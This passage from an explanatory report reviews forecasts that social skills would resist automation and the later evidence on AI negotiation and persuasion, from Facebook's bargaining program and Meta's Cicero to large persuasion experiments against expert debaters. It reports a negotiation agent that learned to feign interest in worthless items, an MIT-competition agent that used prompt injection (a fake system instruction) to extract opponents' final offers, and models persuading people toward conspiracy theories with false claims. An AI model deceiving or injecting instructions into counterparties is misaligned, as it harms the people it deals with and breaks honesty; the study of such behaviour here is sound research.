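Employers sometimes accept a machine that does the job badly. Kiersz notes that automated phone lines were already very common, although most callers had been frustrated by a machine that couldn't understand them. Employers compare a machine with the people who apply for the job, and some applicants also lack social skills. Kiersz cites a New York Federal Reserve survey in which 51% of manufacturing employers and 38% of business leaders said they had trouble finding workers with interpersonal skills.

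### Deming's evidence from the labour market

While Frey and Osborne relied on judgements about technology, David Deming, an economist at Harvard, looked at what had happened to jobs. In a 2015 working paper, he used US census and Department of Labor data to compare jobs that need strong social skills with jobs that don't. The amount of work in tasks that demand social skills rose by 24% between 1980 and 2012, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Jobs that combined high social and high mathematical demands did best. Jobs that needed a lot of mathematics but little social skill grew only weakly, so cognitive skill alone did not explain the pattern. Harvard Graduate School of Education reports that nearly all job growth since 1980 had been in occupations that rely relatively heavily on social skills.

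Deming's explanation is that social skills make it easier for colleagues to trade tasks. Suppose Ana can write a report in one hour but needs three to do a set of accounts, and Ben is the reverse. If each does one report and one set of accounts, each works for four hours. If Ana writes both reports and Ben does both sets of accounts, each works for two. But they also have to agree who does what, explain what they need and sort out misunderstandings. If that takes half an hour each, the trade saves each of them an hour and a half. If they get on so badly that it takes two hours each, the trade saves no time. Good social skills reduce the time this takes, and they matter most in jobs where the work keeps changing and colleagues have to keep dividing it up again.

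Deming wrote that this sort of interaction is "at the heart of the human advantage over machines". His figures support the claim that employers increasingly valued social skills. They give much less support to the idea that the advantage will last, because the figures for 1980 to 2012 would be the same whether machines learned to negotiate in 2025 or never did. Other causes, such as an ageing population that needs more nurses, may also have contributed to the growing demand for social skills.

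Whether Deming's argument holds in the future depends on what machines can do. According to ATD, he thinks understanding people is difficult to automate because it requires reading other people's mental states. This ability is called theory of mind, and researchers can test machines for it directly. If machines acquired it, Deming could still be right about why teams need social skills, but it would no longer follow that only people can supply them.

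### McKinsey's dates

Unlike these economists, the consultancy McKinsey estimated the year in which a machine would be as good as a person at particular social skills. Its research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, published a report on the future of automation in January 2017. World Economic Forum's *Robots are coming, but you still have the edge* (2017) lists the abilities in which the report found people still ahead of machines, including identifying, responding to and displaying social and emotional states. The 2017 estimates below come from a chart that McKinsey published in 2023 to show how far its estimates had moved.

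| Ability | Approximate year of human-level performance, as estimated in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Social and emotional sensing | 2037 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 |
| Coordination with multiple agents | 2045 |
| Social and emotional output | 2048 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 |
| Natural-language understanding | 2055 |

Sensing corresponds to recognising what someone feels, the part of cognitive empathy that Picard's field had worked on. Reasoning covers working out what the feeling means and how to respond. Output is the response itself, and people can judge whether it seems empathic. None of these requires a machine to feel anything, so the three dated predictions are about capabilities that researchers can test.

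McKinsey's text suggests that "human-level" means the level of the median person at tasks done at work. This is roughly the standard of matching ordinary people, although a laboratory test with paid volunteers might not satisfy someone who wanted to see the machine perform in an office. The dates are estimates, not minimums. McKinsey's 31-year forecast of 2048 for emotional output would be very good if machines matched the median worker in 2045, but more than twenty years too late if they did so in the mid-2020s. In 2023, McKinsey brought all three social dates forward, to between 2030 and 2033.

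The order of McKinsey's dates is odd. According to the chart, machines would reason about feelings as well as a typical worker by 2050, but would not understand language that well until 2055. People mostly explain their feelings in words, so it is hard to imagine a machine that could reason about feelings without understanding language. McKinsey probably estimated each ability separately, as if engineers would have to build them one at a time. But a language model learns about words, motives and feelings from the same text, so if one of these dates was far too late, the others probably were too.

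In a 2018 follow-up, the McKinsey Global Institute predicted that the need for social and emotional skills would grow faster between 2016 and 2030 than it had before. This fits the earlier dates, because if machines can't recognise emotions as well as a typical worker until 2037, employers in 2030 will still have to hire people who can. An error in those dates could therefore undermine the forecast.

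### The popular versions

Popular writers tended to repeat the conclusion without its dates and conditions. An MIT News article about Levy and Murnane's book says the best way for people to avoid being replaced is "to be, well, more human". ATD tells workplace trainers that people will keep "a unique advantage over machines" wherever a job calls for teamwork and flexibility. It gives no end date for this advantage, whereas Frey and Osborne had written "unlikely" and "a decade or two".

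The journalist Geoff Colvin reached a wider audience with his 2015 book *Humans Are Underrated*. His main argument was that it was a mistake to keep guessing what computers would be unable to do, since such guesses had often failed. He asked instead which activities people would insist on having other people perform, even if computers could do them. This makes his prediction an acceptance claim, which is more careful than the in-principle claim that the book's subtitle suggests, *What High Achievers Know That Brilliant Machines Never Will*.

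Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher and investor who had run Google's business in China, published *AI Superpowers* in 2018. He expected AI to take over much routine work and argued that people should move into jobs that depend on compassion, because machines cannot love. If he meant that machines have no feelings, he was making the same objection as Jefferson.

The table sorts the predictions by kind and gives the date, if any, by which each should be scored.

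| Source | Prediction | Kind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and Murnane | Complex communication will remain work for people | Job claim, inferred from a capability claim | None |
| Autor (2014) | Jobs that mix routine and interpersonal tasks will probably resist automation | Job claim | "Next few decades" |
| Frey and Osborne | Computers will not soon take over persuading | Capability claim | "Soon" |
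| Frey and Osborne | Computers are unlikely to replace occupations that need complex social intelligence | Job claim | 2023 to 2033 |
| Deming (2015) | People will keep their advantage in working with others | Job claim, inferred from a capability claim | None |
| McKinsey (2017 estimates) | Machines will reach human level at sensing, expressing and reasoning about emotion | Capability claims | 2037, 2048 and 2050 |
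| McKinsey Global Institute (2018) | The need for workers' social and emotional skills will grow faster | Job claim | 2030 |
| Colvin (2015) | People will insist that other people do certain work | Acceptance claim | None |
| Lee (2018) | Machines cannot love | In-principle claim about feeling | None |
| Lee (2018) | Jobs built on compassion will remain for people | Job claim | None |

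## 2017 to 2026: Machines that negotiate

In 2013, Frey and Osborne named negotiation as one of the bottlenecks to automation. By 2017, Facebook researchers had built a program that bargained with strangers in English, and in 2022 Walmart used another to renegotiate supplier contracts. How good these programs are depends on the measure, because a negotiator can do well on one and badly on another.

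### How bargaining is scored

Suppose a seller will take no less than 60 for a table and a buyer will pay up to 100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and they have 40 to divide. At a price of 85, the seller gains 25 of the 40, or 62.5%, and the buyer gains the other 15. Experimenters can work out these shares because they set both limits. They tell each side only its own limit.

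The seller could hold out for 95 and gain 35, or 87.5% of the total gain from the deal. But some buyers will walk away from a gain of only 5. If half of them do, the seller averages 17.5 per negotiation. A seller who settles for 85 and closes nine deals in ten averages 22.5. So a negotiator can win a larger share of each deal and still make less money.

The other side's satisfaction can differ from both of these. The buyer doesn't know the seller's limit, so a buyer who pays 95 after a friendly chat may be happier than one who pays 70 after an hour of insults and may never come back. Researchers usually measure satisfaction with a questionnaire after the talks.

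When people bargain over more than price, they can also increase the deal's total value to both sides. Dan's key ring meant a lot to him and nothing to Priya, so letting him keep it made their deal better for him without making it worse for her. Researchers call bargaining over price alone distributive, and bargaining with room for such trades integrative. A deal is Pareto optimal if no change could help one side without hurting the other.

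### Deal or No Deal

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes Facebook's program for a small integrative game. Two players have to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls) that both can see. Each player has private values for the items, adding up to 10 points. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

The researchers first collected 5,808 conversations between crowd workers and trained the program to predict what a person would write next, given that person's values. The program wrote fluent English but negotiated poorly. There are many ways to word a counter-offer but only a few ways to say yes, so "deal" was often the most likely next message, and the program gave in too easily.

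The researchers then tried two improvements. In self-play, the program bargained against a frozen copy of itself, and training made it more likely to send messages that led to high scores. They froze the copy because the language drifted away from English when both sides kept learning. With planning, the program drafted ten candidates before each message, simulated five ways the conversation could end after each one, and sent the candidate with the best average score.

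The table shows how each version did against people, who thought their opponent was human. The average scores count a failed negotiation as zero.

| Version | Program's average | Person's average | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With self-play | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The last version was the only one to outscore its human partners, averaging 8.0 points to their 7.1 when it reached a deal. But it did no better overall than the version that only imitated people, because so many partners walked away. Lewis and colleagues noticed that it tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked on the frozen copy but annoyed people. The workers earned about 15 cents a conversation, so refusing a stubborn opponent cost them little. People with more at stake might have given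 in more often.

The program also learned to feign interest in items it did not need. In one conversation, the two hats were worth 5 points each to it, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. It began by asking for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it gave up the books and kept the hats, for the maximum 10 points. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their programs had learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. The tactic is misleading, but the program could learn it without representing what the other player believed. It only had to find that asking early for worthless items tended to lead to a higher score.

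### How Cicero chose its words

In 2022, Meta, formerly Facebook, entered a program named Cicero in an online league for the board game Diplomacy. Seven players, each in charge of a European power on the eve of the First World War, compete for regions of the map called supply centres. They send each other private messages and then all move at once. An army often needs another player's support to advance, so players have to make alliances, but they are free to break their promises.

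Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how Cicero produced a message:

1. It predicted what the other players would do. A model trained on records of human games estimated how likely a person would be to make each move, given the board and the conversation so far. Cicero then adjusted these estimates for self-interest.
2. It chose a plan. For itself, it picked the move with the best expected result against those predictions. For the player it was writing to, it looked at the moves that player might plausibly make and picked the one that would help Cicero most.
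3. It wrote a message to fit the plan. If the plan was for the other player to help it into Bulgaria, its language model might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?"
4. It checked the message. Filters threw out drafts that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave away something an enemy could use.

The adjustment in the first step follows a simple formula:

adjusted probability of a move ∝ (probability that a person would make it) × e^(value of the move / λ)

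The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and λ sets how closely the predictions follow human habits. Suppose England has promised not to attack, and the model of human play gives a 20% chance that it will attack anyway. If England would gain λ by attacking rather than holding back, the chance rises to about 40%. If it would gain twice λ, the chance rises to about 65%. Cicero therefore trusted a promise less when the other player had more to gain by breaking it, and it did this without a separate lie detector.

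Cicero replanned whenever it sent or received a message. In one example, it was playing France and offered England a truce, and its next move depended on England's reply. If England agreed, Cicero withdrew its fleet. If England answered that it couldn't trust France, Cicero attacked. If England agreed on condition that France also pull its armies out of two exposed positions, Cicero withdrew the fleet but left the armies where they were.

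Cicero's average score over 40 games was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The players did not know that one of them was a program, and nothing they wrote during the games suggested that they had guessed.

### Tactics or talk?

A program could get these scores by talking well or by moving its pieces well. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They first had copies of Cicero play each other, with three copies in each game allowed to send messages and four kept silent. The most useful kind of real communication gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres over sending random messages from old games, a difference that could easily have been chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 supply centres.

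They then ran 24 games between Cicero and people, most of whom faced several copies of it at once. Before each round of messages, every player entered the moves they were planning. If someone then suggested a different move and the player made it, the researchers counted this as persuasion. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but only 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people succeeded, compared with 21.1% of people's attempts to persuade each other.

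Some of that gap may exist because players distrusted messages they believed came from a program. These players knew they were facing one, and by the end of a game they had usually worked out which powers it controlled. They judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, twice the rate for messages from people, although Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did. Cicero might have persuaded more of the 2022 players, who didn't suspect they were facing a program. The games between copies of Cicero don't resolve this question either, because a copy may respond to messages differently from a person.

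Even so, Wongkamjan and colleagues give good reason to doubt some 2022 reports suggesting that Cicero had mastered negotiation. Cicero won five games in six but persuaded people half as often as they persuaded each other, so much of its advantage must have come from its moves. Bakhtin and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that Cicero considered how its words would affect the current turn but not a relationship over the whole game.

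### Warmth and dominance

Lewis and colleagues had to train a program for one game, and Meta needed a large team to build Cicero. With a modern language model, anyone can make a negotiator by writing a page of instructions. In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a competition to see which instructions worked best. Each entrant wrote a prompt for the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and every agent bargained with every other. The agents negotiated the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The published study covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

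An earlier version of the study, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), used another model to rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness). Warm agents reached more deals and left the other side more satisfied, but they won a smaller share of the value when they did reach a deal. Dominant agents won a larger share but created less value for the two sides to divide. In the lease and job negotiations, warm agents still came out ahead overall because they reached deals more often.

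One entrant called an agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it that only winning mattered. Other agents kept walking away from it, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" did much better. Its instructions were to build rapport like a therapist and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by writing out an analysis of both sides' priorities and setting a point at which it would walk away, which is standard advice for human negotiators.

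Another agent used prompt injection, a trick that would hardly work on a person. It sent opponents what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their opening, middle and final offers and promising that the agent wouldn't see the answer. Many complied. The trick made the agent the best in the competition at claiming value, but its opponents rated it in the bottom 4% for satisfaction.

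Warmth was correlated with success but may not have caused it, because entrants wrote their own prompts and those who wrote warm ones may have written better ones in other ways. The satisfaction scores came from programs filling in a questionnaire meant for people. When people bargained with some of the same agents, their ratings correlated with the programs' ratings at 0.54, so the programs' answers are a rough guide to how a person would feel.

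The rules may also have favoured warmth, because the researchers reminded every agent that it could walk away. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to put up with rudeness.

### Agents that bargain for real people

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its models trade its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how a model interviewed 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then haggled on their behalf for a week without checking back. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the volunteers handed over the actual goods. One agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, but most volunteers were content with the results, and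 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of the four versions, it randomly gave about half the volunteers a smaller, weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, and the weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

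People did not notice the difference. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in another, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. If Anthropic had measured only satisfaction, it would have concluded that the models were equally good.

In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to be aggressive made no significant difference to the prices it got or its chances of a sale, which doesn't fully match the MIT results. The market was friendly, and its volunteers gave their instructions in a short chat, whereas MIT's entrants spent days refining theirs. It also had only 69 participants, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

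Other tests have found similar weaknesses. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that in simulated retail sales, buyers with a weaker agent paid about 2% more than they would have with an equally matched one. One agent with a $500 budget for an iPhone agreed to pay $900, apparently because that was a discount on the usual $1,000.

Language models seem to fall furthest short of people in adjusting to the other side. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and reports that the models fixed on a price at one end of the possible range, however strong or weak their position was, while people adapted as they worked out what the other side wanted. More capable models did not adapt any better. Anthropic's stronger model got better prices, but a model can beat a weaker one on price without learning to read its opponent. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining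 in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) also found that models struggled to adapt to human factors, though extra training on human preferences helped considerably.

Models look better as go-betweens, a role close to negotiation as O\*NET defines it, which is the skill Frey and Osborne rated. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had 344 people bargain in pairs over the sale of a web domain. After some of the pairs had made a deal, a language model interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a better one, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Both sides accepted 87% of the time. The model had an easier job than either negotiator, because both sides told it their private interests and either could reject its proposal and keep the original deal. A human mediator with the same access might have done as well, but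 the experiment didn't include one.

### Supplier negotiation at Walmart

Walmart piloted a negotiating chatbot from a company called Pactum for goods and services that Walmart uses but does not sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. According to the trade event ProcureCon Supply Chain, citing a Harvard Business Review article, Walmart invited 100 small suppliers and the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, compared with the 20% Walmart had hoped for. Walmart saved 1.5% on average and got an extra 35 days to pay.

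Those 35 days also cost suppliers money. If a supplier borrows at 8% a year, waiting 35 days longer to be paid costs it about 0.8% of the bill, or about half as much as the 1.5% discount. The suppliers presumably got something in return, since they agreed, but Walmart's savings don't show what. The savings also don't show what share of the available gains Walmart won, because outside laboratory experiments nobody knows the lowest price a supplier would have taken.

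Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that about three quarters of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator. This counts against the claim that people will insist on dealing with people, at least for small contracts. The article also reports Pactum's statement that its system negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once and saved an average of 3%. Pactum sells the system, so its figures deserve some caution.

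*Procurement in the Age of Automation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports larger savings. The shipping company Maersk saved 7% to 8% on $1 billion of spending a year compared with manual negotiation, and Walmart International gained at least 5% on more than $7 billion. But the article's examples of automation also include Google's electronic auctions, which can save a lot of money without any social skill because suppliers can compete on price without conversation.

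Much of this negotiation did not happen before. An article about Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026) points out that companies never negotiate with most of their suppliers because they don't have enough staff. A chatbot that gets 1.5% off a shopping-cart contract only has to do better than no negotiation, and it may not replace any human buyers. So Walmart's results meet the standard of ordinary use for a narrow kind of deal, but they are weak evidence against Frey and Osborne's claim about occupations.

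### Longer and more complicated deals

The prediction that machines could not bargain has failed for short, typed negotiations over a few clear issues. Programs have matched crowd workers at dividing hats and books, traded real goods to their owners' satisfaction and closed thousands of small commercial contracts. There is much less evidence on how they perform against skilled professionals. *PieArena* (2026), a test from Yale, starts to fill this gap by using cases from business-school negotiation courses and including matches between people and models.

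Researchers mostly have programs bargain with other programs because it is cheap. A Yale analysis of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models did the same (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026). But the Facebook program did far better against a frozen copy of itself than against people, who were less willing to tolerate its behavior. The evidence on how well results carry over from programs to people is mixed, according to *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026).

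They also ask what happens when the same parties meet again. Warmth might become more effective as trust builds, and dominance less so as the other side grows resentful. MIT's competition couldn't test this because each negotiation was a single encounter. An agent that tricks a supplier into revealing its final offer may do very well once, but if the supplier discovers the trick, it probably won't work the following year.

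Cicero remains the best evidence on talks with many sides, and it had only five minutes per turn to negotiate. Bakhtin and colleagues expected longer turns to be harder, because players would discuss their plans in more detail. A treaty or a merger can take months, and the people on each side may disagree among themselves and have to persuade someone else to accept the result.

All of these negotiations also took place in writing. Typing may have helped the programs, since nobody could hear them hesitate, but it also kept them from hearing the other side hesitate. Priya was standing next to Dan when she learned that he was grieving. A program that saw only his curt messages might have taken him for a tough negotiator. Even Procurement Magazine's enthusiastic article accepts that major contracts and strategic suppliers still need human judgment and relationships.

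## 2019 to 2026: Machines that persuade

Persuasion, which requires changing someone's opinion and not just reaching a deal with them, is another of Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. The best-known early machine built for it was IBM's Project Debater. In February 2019 it debated Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, before an audience in San Francisco, arguing that governments should subsidise preschools. The program searched a large collection of newspaper articles for claims and evidence on its side, arranged them into a speech and read it aloud. Natarajan won because he changed more of the audience's minds.

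IBM's team published an account of the system in 2021. Hackenburg and colleagues, who later ran their own contests between AI and debaters, write that such early systems could not match professionals' rhetorical performance. Frey and Osborne's prediction that computers would not soon take over persuading still held eight years after they made it.

### Experiments with ordinary people

Language models made persuasion much easier to study. Researchers could recruit people online, ask how much they agreed with a statement, let them chat with a model or a person, and then ask again. Francesco Salvi and colleagues ran such an experiment with GPT-4, and Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran another in which the human persuaders could earn bonuses. In both, the models persuaded people about as well as the online workers they were compared with, or better.

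In 2024 Thomas Costello and two colleagues tested whether a model could change beliefs that were thought to resist facts. They had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. The experiment showed that a machine could change stubborn beliefs, but not whether a person with the same facts and patience could have done it too, because no human persuaders took part, as Linch (2026) points out in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought.

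In 2025, Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven comparisons of models and people and found no overall difference in persuasiveness (g = 0.02, or a fiftieth of a standard deviation). The individual studies disagreed widely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, attributes most of the variation to which model the researchers used, what topic it argued about, and whether it held a conversation or wrote a single message. An average over old and new models, or over single messages and conversations, is weak evidence of what the best model can do in a live chat.

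### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to separate these influences. The researchers had 76,977 people in the UK each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and varied the model's size, training and instructions. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect, which was around 10 points for a typical good model.

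| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence, instead of just "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| A reward model to choose each reply, for open models | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A reward model to choose each reply, for leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

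The researchers trained a second program, the reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one the reward model rated most persuasive. With this help, a model small enough to run on a laptop became as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Ordinary post-training also mattered, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by more than 3 points in persuasiveness.

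The researchers tried several ways of tailoring a model's arguments to each person's psychology, including telling it the person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. No method added as much as one point to the model's persuasive effect, though many people had worried that AI would persuade this way. Models told to use either of two techniques that depend on understanding the listener were less persuasive than models with no particular strategy. The techniques were moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks open questions, listens without judging and swaps personal stories.

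Instructions to provide information worked best, apparently because they led models to make more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation when told to provide information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion across strategies was 0.76, but with only eight strategies, the true figure could be almost anything from zero to one. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

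### The experiments against experts

The 2025 study had no human persuaders. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 295 of them, from random online workers to world-champion debaters, and ran four experiments with 6,923 people as the audience. In the first three, each conversation went like this:

1. A participant from the survey site Prolific, who earned about £12 an hour, rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100.
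2. Software paired the participant at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, for the control group, an AI that chatted about a neutral subject.
3. The two typed to each other, for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told the participant whether the partner was human. The software blocked copying and pasting, so that no human could borrow text from a chatbot.
4. The participant rated the proposal again.

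People may change their answers because they have had time to think or have seen the question before, so the researchers compared final ratings with those of a control group who had chatted about something else. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all given the instruction that had worked best in 2025, which was to supply information.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
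|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | The above and 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The first experiment covered the first three groups. To find the tournament winners, the researchers had 1,154 online workers compete over four rounds and invited roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten proposals, voting for the ones they expected to argue best.

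The debaters also had a financial incentive to persuade. The best performer in the group won £1,000, and each conversation paid a bonus of £15 multiplied by the debater's effect relative to the AI's, so a debater half as persuasive as the AI would get £7.50. The average bonus was about £8.50.

Even the most persuasive person in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to one of the human groups.

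### What coaching and a speed limit changed

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back to study the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. After eight hours of this, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims.

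Coaching helped the debaters only a little. Their effect rose by about 1 point, which could have been chance. The AI's lead fell from 4.6 to 4.1 points, but this slightly understates the change because the first figure compares the debaters with the AI's average over three experiments. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 behind after it.

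The researchers then slowed the AI down. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. A new version of the AI had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep it to the debaters' average length. Models are bad at obeying word limits, so the researchers reset the target every day to correct for earlier errors. For example, if the goal is an average of 54 words and the model averages 60 over the first half of the experiment, the target for the second half is 48.

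When limited to human speed and length, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7. The AI's lead over the best human group therefore depended on how much it could write.

### Canvassers and donations

Debaters practise winning arguments in front of judges, which is different from changing a stranger's mind. The third experiment therefore used canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who earned £140 an hour. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations with members of the public. They did worse than the debaters, but the experiment did not fully test them, because canvassers work face to face and here they had to type to people they couldn't see.

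In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This time the AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

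Linch thinks the researchers overstate the importance of this result, because the sums were fractions of a pound and the choice may be a poor guide to larger gifts. That seems right, since AppcoUK's real donors to Save the Children gave an average of about £36 each. Someone giving away 50 pence they unexpectedly received ten minutes earlier hasn't had to find a bank card or think about next month's rent. The experiment does show that the AI could change what people did as well as what they said, and that experienced fundraisers did much worse at the same small task.

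### Does supplying more information count as a social skill?

O\*NET defines persuasion by its result, a change in people's minds or behaviour. By that definition the AI can persuade, and in these chats it did so better than any group of people the researchers could find. But Frey and Osborne expected persuasion to resist automation because it requires social intelligence, such as the ability to recognise an emotion and respond to it well. A machine that persuades by writing faster might have avoided the need for social intelligence, as the automated checkout avoided the need for friendliness.

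There is good evidence for this view. In 2025, information about the listener hardly helped the models, and in 2026 the speed limit removed the AI's lead. The limit also made participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fall by about 12 points each, while their ratings of how well the partner understood them fell by only about 7.

But the slowed AI still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, about twice as far as random laypeople did, with no advantage over them in speed or message length. Quantity explains why the AI beat the debaters, but not how a machine limited to 55 words at a time could match debaters who had researched the issues for hours and trained against it. It is also unclear whether human persuaders succeed through the skills that economists had in mind. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's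 values or careful listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Among humans too, those who made more factual claims changed more minds.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. The coached debaters' 54% increase came to 1.6 extra claims, so they must have made between four and five per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen their points better, or done something else that counting claims doesn't capture. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with similar numbers of claims, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive, though that could be chance. On this evidence, an expert's individual claims may still be more persuasive than a machine's, and the machine may have the overall advantage because it can make so many more of them.

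Another possible explanation is that people argue back less against a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant chatted with a language model about questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less, because they saw no point in trying to change a program's mind, and the AI persuaded them more. In the contests with experts, nobody told participants who their partner was, but receiving 294 words in under a second was a strong clue. The slowed AI seemed more human to them, so the speed limit may have removed this advantage along with the extra claims.

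Knowing that a chatbot is an AI does not always change how persuasive it is. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. It introduced itself to some people as an AI and to others as Nicole, a teacher from El Paso. The two versions were equally persuasive. People may hold firmer views about immigration than about exercise and defend them against anyone, but neither experiment tested that.

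In the contests with experts, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell which partners had made things up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that 3,996 Americans were undecided about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted the AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Telling the models to use only accurate information made their arguments for conspiracies much less persuasive, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for them. The 2024 result therefore does not mean that models are persuasive because they are right.

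### How long the effects last

All these figures describe people who had just finished a conversation, but a campaign needs voters to remember the argument on election day. Chen and colleagues found that an initial effect of about 13 points on support for the tuition policy had shrunk to about 5 after five weeks. In the 2025 study of 19 models, the effect faded at a similar rate, with 36% to 42% of it left after a month.

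In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from their first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the effect of talking to the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

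This counts against the suspicion that the participants were just being polite to the researchers, since few people would keep that up for ten months. It also counts against the idea that the AI had merely overwhelmed them. Psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much thought tend to fade quickly, so if the AI had overwhelmed people, its effects should have faded faster than those of the human persuaders, but they didn't. Still, one chat with a very persuasive machine changes most people's opinions only slightly.

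### Persuasion outside experiments

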